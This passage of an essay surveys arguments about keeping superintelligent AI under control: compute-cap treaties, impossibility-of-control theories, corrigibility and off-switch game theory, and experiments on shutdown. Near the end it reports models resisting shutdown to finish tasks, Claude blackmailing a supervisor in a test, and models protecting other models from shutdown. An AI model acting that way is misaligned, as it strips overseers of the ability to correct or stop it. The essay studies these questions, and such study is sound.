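The nuclear analogy fails on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's project before the superintelligence exists, so it has to know how close the rival is. It may face a superintelligence that can defend itself if it acts too late, or start a war over an ordinary commercial project if it acts too early. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that setting thresholds and watching rival projects are open-ended problems with no purely technical solution. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy many of Iran's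 uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

MIRI's agreement includes deterrence too, since it permits attacks as a last resort and would gather chips in known places where they are easier to disable. But it would define violations in numbers and let states inspect before they attacked, so they would guess less often. That makes it the better arrangement if the main powers will sign it, though deterrence may be all they have if they won't.

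### Defection, secrecy, cost and power

One objection is that some countries will refuse to join, and careful countries will lose their lead to reckless ones. MIRI replies that a coalition doesn't need every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is convincing for most of the world, which can't make such chips, but much less so if the defector is the United States, or China, which has a growing chip industry. MIRI mentions that the two countries could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or build chips that need permission from several governments to keep running, but the draft treaty requires neither.

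Secret projects are a harder problem. *An International Agreement* estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and records of legal sales may not show where those chips are. Under MIRI's assumptions, even 1,000 of them could reach the training limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues argue that a large project needs many people and a lot of equipment, so a determined intelligence service would probably notice it. They concede that the agreement would not withstand a new method that needed far less computing, and that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement.

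Limiting the hardware would require large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other dangerous industry. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has little reason to support the agreement. Aguirre argues that people could get most of the benefits from specialised AI tools, and could still build more powerful systems later if they learned to do it safely, though he admits that some medical advances would take longer. His higher cap would sacrifice less than MIRI's, but it would permit models as large as GPT-6 Astra, which is more than 900 times MIRI's limit.

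The agreement would also concentrate power. Governments would watch researchers, inspect training data and oversee most of the world's AI chips, and two of them would hold vetoes. Scher and colleagues accept that this could help authoritarian governments, but think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument works only if those people could control it, which MIRI doubts. A simpler argument would be that extinction is worse than surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest practical safeguards, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement and checking only large-scale computing. Limiting checks to large-scale computing is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers as few as 17 chips.

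### Where governments stand

Governments are a long way from such an agreement. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty from 2023, had already noted his support for an AI body similar to the IAEA. But Guterres can't oblige countries to meet the deadline.

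Two weeks before his call, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it, and MIRI's agreement can't work without them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It comes closest to the preventive view, but none of the three was law in early December, and an American law would not stop development in China.

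In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the whole agreement at once. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. Later they could set up secure communication channels, warn each other of major training runs and test ways to verify limits. So far they have taken a few small steps. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, and the Chip Security Act would help the United States track the chips it exports, though not the ones it keeps. MIRI thinks an alarming crisis or near miss could change the politics quickly. It might, but it could also come too late, because the agreement is supposed to take effect before anyone trains an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

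## The view that lasting control is impossible

MIRI wants to stop anyone from building a superintelligence because it doubts that people could control one. Some researchers go further and argue that no method could keep one under control for long. If they are right, switches, licences and proofs can only delay the loss of control, and controlling the hardware is useful mainly for preventing a superintelligence from being built.

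*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the broadest version of this claim. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how humanity could "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and concludes that it couldn't. He thinks people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI, and he regards off-switches and other capability controls as temporary at best. He concentrates on the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it.

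Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is. The complaint is reasonable, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that the claim "you can't" covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single working example would refute it.

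Yudkowsky also distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that somebody has proved the impossibility from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy is aiming for a proof. Other researchers have tried to construct one from the theory of computation, the speed and skill of a superintelligence, or evolution, and some come much closer than others.

### No perfect harm detector

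Operators might want to inspect a superintelligence's program before every run and allow the run only if it would harm nobody. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no inspection program could always make this decision correctly.

The argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can work out which will happen for every possible program and input. A modern version of the proof supposes that someone has a perfect predictor. They could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The contrary program runs for ever if the prediction is yes and stops if it is no. When given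 its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what was predicted, so the predictor isn't perfect.

Alfonseca and colleagues get from halting to harm like this:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone while it is isolated, so the new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
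4. Ask a perfect harm detector about the new program. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs for ever.
5. This would work for every T and I, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm detector.

For example, T could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. To classify even this simple ten-line program, the harm detector would have to determine whether Goldbach was right.

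To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program an ordinary computer can, and that at least one action open to it would harm people. Both assumptions seem safe. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by Rice's theorem, the same difficulty affects almost any question about what programs do. One such question is whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

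The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that every detector must fail on some program, but a detector could still be right about a great many programs, including the one that people are worried about. The paper's own example, the "busy beaver", now illustrates this well. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all the very simple programs of a given size. In 2016 the best known candidate with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 other programs that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs proved that the candidate was the champion by determining whether each of the trillions of five-state programs stops, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

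A safety inspector also doesn't need to approve every harmless program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, and their proof depends on both halves of that definition. A checker that refused every program it couldn't clear would turn away some harmless ones, but it need never let a harmful one through. Omohundro's proof-checking machines rely on the same principle.

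The paper responds that such methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would have powerful sensors and take in the state of the whole world. That may well be true, but then the objection is that a cautious checker would refuse too much useful work, and no one can use computability theory to determine how much it would refuse.

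The halting problem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited time and memory. A real chip that needs a licence will stop when its allowance runs out, so its program is certain to halt. In principle, someone could learn what the program would do in that time by simulating it. Alfonseca and colleagues think this is hopeless in practice, and this is the strongest part of their argument. The simulation would have to contain the superintelligence and a good enough model of the world for it to act on. The operators were hoping to find out what a superintelligence would do without running one, but running one may be the quickest way to find out.

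The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from cutting the power. Unplugging a server stops every program on it, so no one has to predict which ones are harmful. The theorem does matter for deciding when to unplug it, since no monitor can be right about every program. But Alfonseca and colleagues point out that billions of programs already run without any formal guarantee of safety, and that people are confident enough to use them. They don't think it is obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they admit that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

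### Speed, skill and the slow chief executive

Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would be uncontrollable for more practical reasons. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025), which he published eight months after proposing his caps on computing, begins by defining what people would lose. Meaningful human control has five conditions:

- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand what the system is doing and why.
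- **Goal modification:** they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can set limits on what it does.
- **Decision override:** they can say no to a particular decision.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can turn it off.

Control of the hardware provides the last of these and some of the third, since people could cap the system's chips or cut its connections, but it does little for the rest. People might therefore keep a working off-switch and still lack meaningful control in Aguirre's sense, because they couldn't follow what the system was doing or correct it without stopping it altogether. They would be like a board of directors whose only power over the management was to close the company. That power is real but clumsy, and the board would be more reluctant to use it if the company were important.

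Aguirre gives three reasons for thinking that people would lose control. One is that they would be trying to restrain a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent, which he calls "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints".

"Regardless" is too strong, because the outcome depends on position as well as skill. A world chess champion with only a king left would lose to a club player who still had a queen, and a superintelligence whose weights were on a disk in a locked room could do nothing at all. The better version of Aguirre's point is that people don't know all the rules of the game. Unlike chess players, who can list every legal move, engineers who design a sealed enclosure can list only the attacks that somebody has thought of. People would also have to let the system do something to get any benefit from it.

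The argument from speed is more original, because it applies even to a system that wants to cooperate. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a human chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed. Jack Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, explains in his newsletter (*Import AI 435*, 2025) that several working weeks go by at the company whenever the chief executive sleeps. (Eight hours' sleep would be 400 hours for the company, or ten weeks of 40 hours.) The staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for every answer, so they find ways to work around the boss. Gradually the company starts making its own decisions, and the chief executive is only nominally in charge. Clark finds this "quite persuasive" and thinks such arguments are becoming harder to rebut.

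Aguirre gave another example in *AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. Suppose someone who thinks and acts a thousand times faster than you has agreed to invent a fusion reactor for you. They ask whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If you take an hour to reply, they wait the equivalent of six weeks, and they have hundreds of other questions. Even an obedient worker would start guessing your answers. He said a person could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors.

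Humans' limited understanding is a problem, as well as speed. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Similarly, if ants could give orders to people, they could hardly have an opinion on most of what people do.

Experience so far is evidence against the view that lasting control is impossible. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software far better than they are, even if it makes many decisions for them. For example, people still control chess programs that play much better than they do. But a chess program does only one task and then waits for input. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Aguirre said that the danger comes from combining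 intelligence and generality with autonomy, the ability to keep acting without human input. He regards autonomy and control as almost opposites.

In the same interview, Aguirre gave what looks like the best reply to the argument from speed. If a system has to keep coming back for approval, he said, then "it runs at your speed". So people could control a very fast system by making it wait for them, for example by using chips that stop without regular permission.

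Pausing an AI for human review would slow it greatly, though perhaps less than one might expect. An AI that works 50 times faster than a person would finish a 40-hour week's work in 48 minutes. If it then had to pause for eight hours while somebody reviewed the results, it would be idle 91 per cent of the time but would still do about four and a half times as much work as a person. It would still be very useful, but a competitor that skipped the review would get 11 times more work out of the same system. Eight hours might also be far too short for a reviewer to understand a week of superhuman engineering, let alone notice that the AI had hidden something in it. Weaker AI systems could help with the review, if people had good reason to trust them.

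Aguirre's last reason concerns people. Companies and countries are racing each other and save money by delegating more to AI, and a system might also spread on its own, all of which works against careful control. Aguirre concludes that the race is self-defeating, because whoever builds the first superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". AI would begin to absorb power instead of giving it to its owners as a tool does.

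That is a forecast about how people will behave, and they could behave differently. Aguirre partly accepts this. He allows that a technical path to a controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist", through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually, but he thinks it would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. So although he describes superintelligence as fundamentally uncontrollable, his argument is that people are very unlikely to control it on the present course.

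*Keep the Future Human* recommends hardware limits even though its executive summary calls superhuman AI "inherently uncontrollable". The two positions are consistent because the limits would apply to people before superhuman AI existed.

### Machines that evolve

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained Landry's reasoning to a wider audience, think that control would fail even if an AI had excellent motives and nobody was racing to build it. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that it is impossible in principle to build a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life, so the only way to be safe would be not to build one.

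The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI becomes self-sufficient. Machines run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and power stations that make their own parts, and they no longer need people for anything.
2. Parts wear out and the machines replace them. The AI also learns new code and changes its hardware, so the population of components is always varying.
3. Some components happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help similar components to last longer or multiply. Those components become more common.
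4. Machines do well in conditions that kill people. Factories melt silicon at about 1,400°C, finished chips run best in the cold, and hardware can tolerate toxic chemicals and a lack of oxygen or water.
5. Over time, the machines' effects on their surroundings make the Earth better for machines, and eventually people can't live there.

In the discussion beneath his main article on the subject, *The Control Problem*, Ellen insists that the third step involves no motive. Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths on their front legs that later proved useful for gliding and then flying, though no dinosaur wanted feathers. In the same way, an AI might sincerely wish people well while its factories and components slowly changed in ways it never chose. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, presents this as a danger that would remain even after people had solved the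 problem of the AI's goals. Its writer doesn't take a side, but became less sceptical after understanding the argument better.

The theory's first step matters most to people who control the hardware, because the theory applies only to machinery that doesn't need people. Today's AI still depends on people at every stage. If they kept control of even one indispensable stage, the machines wouldn't be self-sufficient.

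Ellen's own reasoning suggests that this would help. In the same discussion, someone asked why people can toilet-train a child but couldn't teach machines to leave the Earth alone. Ellen answered that children depend on adults, so evolution has favoured children who listen to them, whereas a self-sufficient AI would have no need to listen to people. An AI that did depend on people would therefore seem to be under some pressure to keep them alive and cooperative. This makes the theory partly an argument for substrate control, as long as people don't automate the last stage to save money and the AI can't find a way to do without them.

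### Could the machines correct the drift?

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence that cared about people could monitor its factories, spot harmful changes and reverse them. Evolution worked on dinosaurs because they couldn't inspect their own genes and undo changes.

Ellen replies that this requires a feedback loop. The AI has to detect the effects of its components, model them, predict where they will lead, compare the prediction with what people need, and correct the difference. But the machinery interacts with a world more complicated than itself, and a finite set of sensors and processors can't measure and model all of those interactions. Some effects will therefore always escape correction, and selection can act on them. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen describes error correction as a narrow form of selection. The question is whether it can counteract the much broader selection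 in the rest of the world.

This has some merit, but incomplete control isn't enough to establish Ellen's conclusion. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modelling every molecule of air. An AI with the goal of keeping the Earth habitable wouldn't have to track every effect of every component. Any change that was going to kill people would have to reach them somehow, so the AI could measure the conditions they need, such as clean water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature, and shut down whatever was making those conditions worse.

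Slow changes also give the AI many chances to catch them, but repeated checks help only if they don't all share the same weakness. If the AI had no sensor for a particular poison, or didn't know it was poisonous, it would miss the poison however many times it checked. Ellen's argument depends on the AI having blind spots like these.

Computers can also copy information far more faithfully than living things can. A machine can compare a copy of its code with a 256-bit fingerprint of the original, and a random error would go undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ times. An AI could protect its most important goals this way indefinitely. However, much of the variation in Ellen's account comes from learning and redesign, which the AI does on purpose. It couldn't keep everything fixed and still adapt, and the theory concerns the effects of all the machinery, including parts unrelated to its goals.

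A reader who debated *The Control Problem* with Ellen suggested that the machines might instead go elsewhere in the solar system, or live in symbiosis with people, as different organisms sometimes do. Ellen answers the point about space quite well. A population of components doesn't decide things as a person does, and if most of the machines left, those that stayed would inherit the Earth's factories and resources. Ellen's only reply about symbiosis is that cooperation between living things is no guide to cooperation between living things and machines. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that such cooperation is impossible.

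The reader also mentioned India's sacred cows. Hindus could have eaten them, but most have not for many centuries, so an intelligent species can resist an apparent advantage for a very long time. Another participant suggested that the custom survives because it is economically useful, since a poor family with no land can own a cow and let it graze on other people's. If so, the example supports the reader's argument less than it seemed to. Ellen rejected the example altogether, arguing that people aren't self-sufficient machinery.

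The claim that control is impossible in principle is still a conjecture, and a rigorous test would be more useful than further analogies. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a research proposal, quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, who suggests representing the AI and its controller as functions that operate on zeros and ones. Researchers could vary how complex each function is and how thoroughly it scrambles its input, a quality he calls "hashiness". They could then look for the point at which the controller can no longer keep the AI's output acceptable. This would show, at least in a simple model, whether the limits on feedback are as severe as Ellen believes.

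The reader concluded that Landry and Ellen have at best shown "practical unsolvability", meaning that the problem may be too hard for people to solve even though a solution is logically possible. Ellen disagreed, but pointed out that practical unsolvability would be enough reason to restrict AI development. He is right that the difference would hardly matter to a government, but it should matter to engineers, because a practical obstacle can shrink as people learn more.

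### A small risk, repeated

Some impossibility claims are true mainly because of how their supporters define control. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that people can't have complete control of an advanced AI, defined as predicting everything it does and having it meet every safety requirement. Few people would disagree, since nobody has that kind of control over a refinery, a dog or a large computer program. But someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence would want to know whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a billion, and the definition leaves that open.

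Yampolskiy answers that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety." Taken literally, this would forbid the many things people do that carry some tiny risk of catastrophe, but it is more convincing for control that has to last, because any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually. If a set of safeguards has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing irreversibly each year, the chance that it fails is about 10 per cent within a century and about 63 per cent within a thousand years.

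That still doesn't show that lasting control is impossible, because the yearly risk could fall. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be less than 2 per cent. People would have to keep improving their safeguards about that fast, against a system that might be improving faster. But they might need control for only 20 years, while they learned how to build an AI they could trust without it. In that case, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would add up to about 2 per cent.

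## The view that the system's motives matter more than the switch

Some researchers think the best protection is a superintelligence that doesn't try to escape control. Like Bostrom, they treat limits on hardware as a supplement.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thought would be only slightly harder for an extremely intelligent system. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, conclude that it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

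Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, compares this with MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. With a more powerful agent, it also depends on what the agent wants. (Thornley uses the word loosely. An agent "wants" something if it acts as though it did, as MuZero acts as though it wanted checkmate.)

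### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

An AI may avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and colleagues add that an AI has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, even if it learns that its programmers meant to give it different ones, because the change would look bad by the standard of its current goals.

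Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the argument that an AI would resist shutdown proves too little. An AI may have many goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, resisting shutdown would work against that goal. The argument also has to cover the cases that matter most, in which continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many goals, so an AI with those goals would have a reason to stop.

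Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument more rigorous in 2023. They assume that an AI is equally likely to have learned any of the many goals that would lead to the same behaviour in training. In a new situation, shutdown is one outcome, while staying on may lead to many others. If there were nine comparable alternatives to shutdown, a patient AI would prefer shutdown under at most about one in ten of these goals.

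Thorstad rejects the assumption. People who have learned not to steal probably won't steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one before, and today's models also apply what they have learned to new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that a fact about most of the goals an agent could have is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

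These objections are fair, and nobody has proved that a superintelligence would resist shutdown. But the objections depend on the AI caring enough about people's wishes to accept shutdown even when staying on would be useful to it, so its developers would have to make sure it did.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its own off-switch working. The robot wants whatever a certain person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and can either take it at once without consulting the person, propose it and let the person allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0.

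Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who always judges correctly would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better to leave the switch alone because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

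Now suppose the person errs with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 6(1 − *e*). A bad one goes ahead with probability *e*, which contributes −4*e*. Deferring is therefore worth 6 − 10*e*. If the person errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5, much better than acting at once. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better to disable the switch.

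The figure of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only to people who err less often than it expects to. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, the person must err less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain, the person must never err. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch. A superintelligence might have equally good reasons to think that adults err often.

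Higher stakes make the robot more cautious. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of −1,000. The expected value of acting at once is now about −40, so the robot would never bypass the person. It would defer to anyone who erred less than about 16 per cent of the time, and otherwise switch itself off. Thorstad similarly argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, so an AI that cared about people would take it seriously.

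However, the robot in this game already wants what the person wants. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty helps if the developers have described people's wishes wrongly. In their example, an AI that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist people who wanted to turn it off to stop it drugging them. Too much uncertainty is also a problem. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, note that a very uncertain robot would ask about everything and be too inefficient to be useful.

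### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues wanted to give an AI an ordinary goal and a shutdown button without giving it any reason to interfere with the button. The AI should:

- shut down if people press the button;
- not try to prevent them from pressing it;
- not press it itself or try to make them press it;
- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

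The rule against seeking shutdown matters because an AI that badly wanted to shut down might do something harmful to get people to press the button. Thornley's version of the problem also requires the AI to pursue its goals competently, since developers might choose a useful agent that disobeys if the only obedient ones they could build were useless.

The difficulty is deciding how much the AI should value shutting down. Suppose it can do work worth 100 if it stays on, and expects people to press the button with probability 0.5. For a cost of 10, it could make sure that they don't press it, or make sure that they do. Its options are then worth:

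| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 150 | 90 | 190 |

The AI prevents the button press if shutting down is worth too little to it, and causes the press if shutting down is worth too much. In this example, it leaves the button alone only if that value is between 80 and 120. If the AI lost 1 unit of value by interfering instead of 10, the range would shrink to between 98 and 102.

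Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to shutdown, so that it values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on. It would then have no reason to sabotage the shutdown button, but no reason to maintain it either. Soares and colleagues go further and ask for a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction. It would repair a broken button or at least report it, and would preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changed. This could help where hardware control is weakest, because a corrigible AI that had spread to other machines would tell people where its copies were. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise counts a system as shut down only if any agents it has created have stopped too.

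Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. An agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of those preferences. A patient agent will also make sacrifices to control whether the button is pressed. For example, a useful research agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today. Under Thornley's conditions, the same agent would give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. Less patient agents would sacrifice less, but they would also be worse at long projects.

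Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what people ask for. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found, yet drop it when its owner says so. The first theorem assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. That assumption wouldn't hold for an AI that respected requests. Thorstad's dog doesn't always obey, but, Thorstad writes, "he will not eat me". People have thousands of years of experience with dogs and none with superintelligence, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

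### Proposals still in play

Researchers are still looking for preferences that avoid these results. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on the off-switch game by combining uncertainty about what people want with preferences that leave some options unranked. The goal is to make blocking a shutdown always worse for the AI than some other choice.

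Thornley has since proposed agents with no preference between running for a long time and a short time. Such an agent would try to work well whether it had an hour or a day, but it wouldn't give up anything to turn the hour into a day. In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, and the agents got close to the best possible scores.

Thorstad objects to how those scores measure usefulness. In one example, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. The neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax. That loss of usefulness might be acceptable in a superintelligence, especially if people could decide how long the system ran.

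Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose making shutdown the AI's final goal. If the AI became able to escape its restrictions, it would use that ability to turn itself off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares such a design to a pressure valve, because a weak system can't shut itself down and does useful work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson think the danger of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. But even if the design worked perfectly, people would get very little work out of a superintelligence, because it would probably be strong enough to turn itself off.

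### What models do when people tell them to stop

Experiments can show how today's models behave, but not what a superintelligence would do. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive study so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

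Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a similar test at Google DeepMind, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. It used a stricter measure, on which the model complied only if it went straight on to trigger the shutdown. Gemini did so in 7 per cent of runs without any warning, and in 84 per cent when the researchers had told it to comply with any shutdown message. When they made clear that this came before the maths, and explained how to comply, it did so every time. It also complied every time when they added that they would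 wipe the model and replace it. (With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.)

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the shutdown test's instructions were ambiguous and that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive. Gemini often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. It always complied when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths.

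A commenter on the article replied that this is exactly what the theory predicts. The model resisted shutdown because shutdown would have prevented it from finishing its task. It would do the same with other tasks, and people can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers answered that a model is much safer if people can set its goals and limits in plain language than if it has lasting goals of its own. Both points seem right, since the test shows that the goal of finishing a task can be enough to cause resistance, but that a clear instruction can usually override it.

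An unfinished task does not explain other experiments as easily. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude 4 read fictional emails in which a supervisor was planning to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In another version, most of the models tested resorted to blackmail even though they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

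*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) found that every model it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect itself or another model from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) contrasts this with Google DeepMind research in which such behaviour almost disappeared once researchers removed prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Dawn Song, who worked on the peer-preservation study, told Fortune that its prompts contained no such language.

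The largest recent test looks at ordinary work. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recorded sessions of software work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its real operator. Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on real developers' conversations. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the check, and others in which they hid a fake request in a file that the model was reading. The results for the command-line tasks were:

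| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

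Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion. A model that obeys every "stop" message is easy to sabotage, and a signature helps it tell genuine orders from fake ones, as it does for the chips in Petrie's design. But some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often to finish their work. When one order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

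Failure rates this low could still matter for a system with many copies. If 10,000 copies each had a 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring a genuine request to stop, about 30 would carry on. Operators could cut those off by force, so a hardware switch is useful even when the system is mostly willing to stop.

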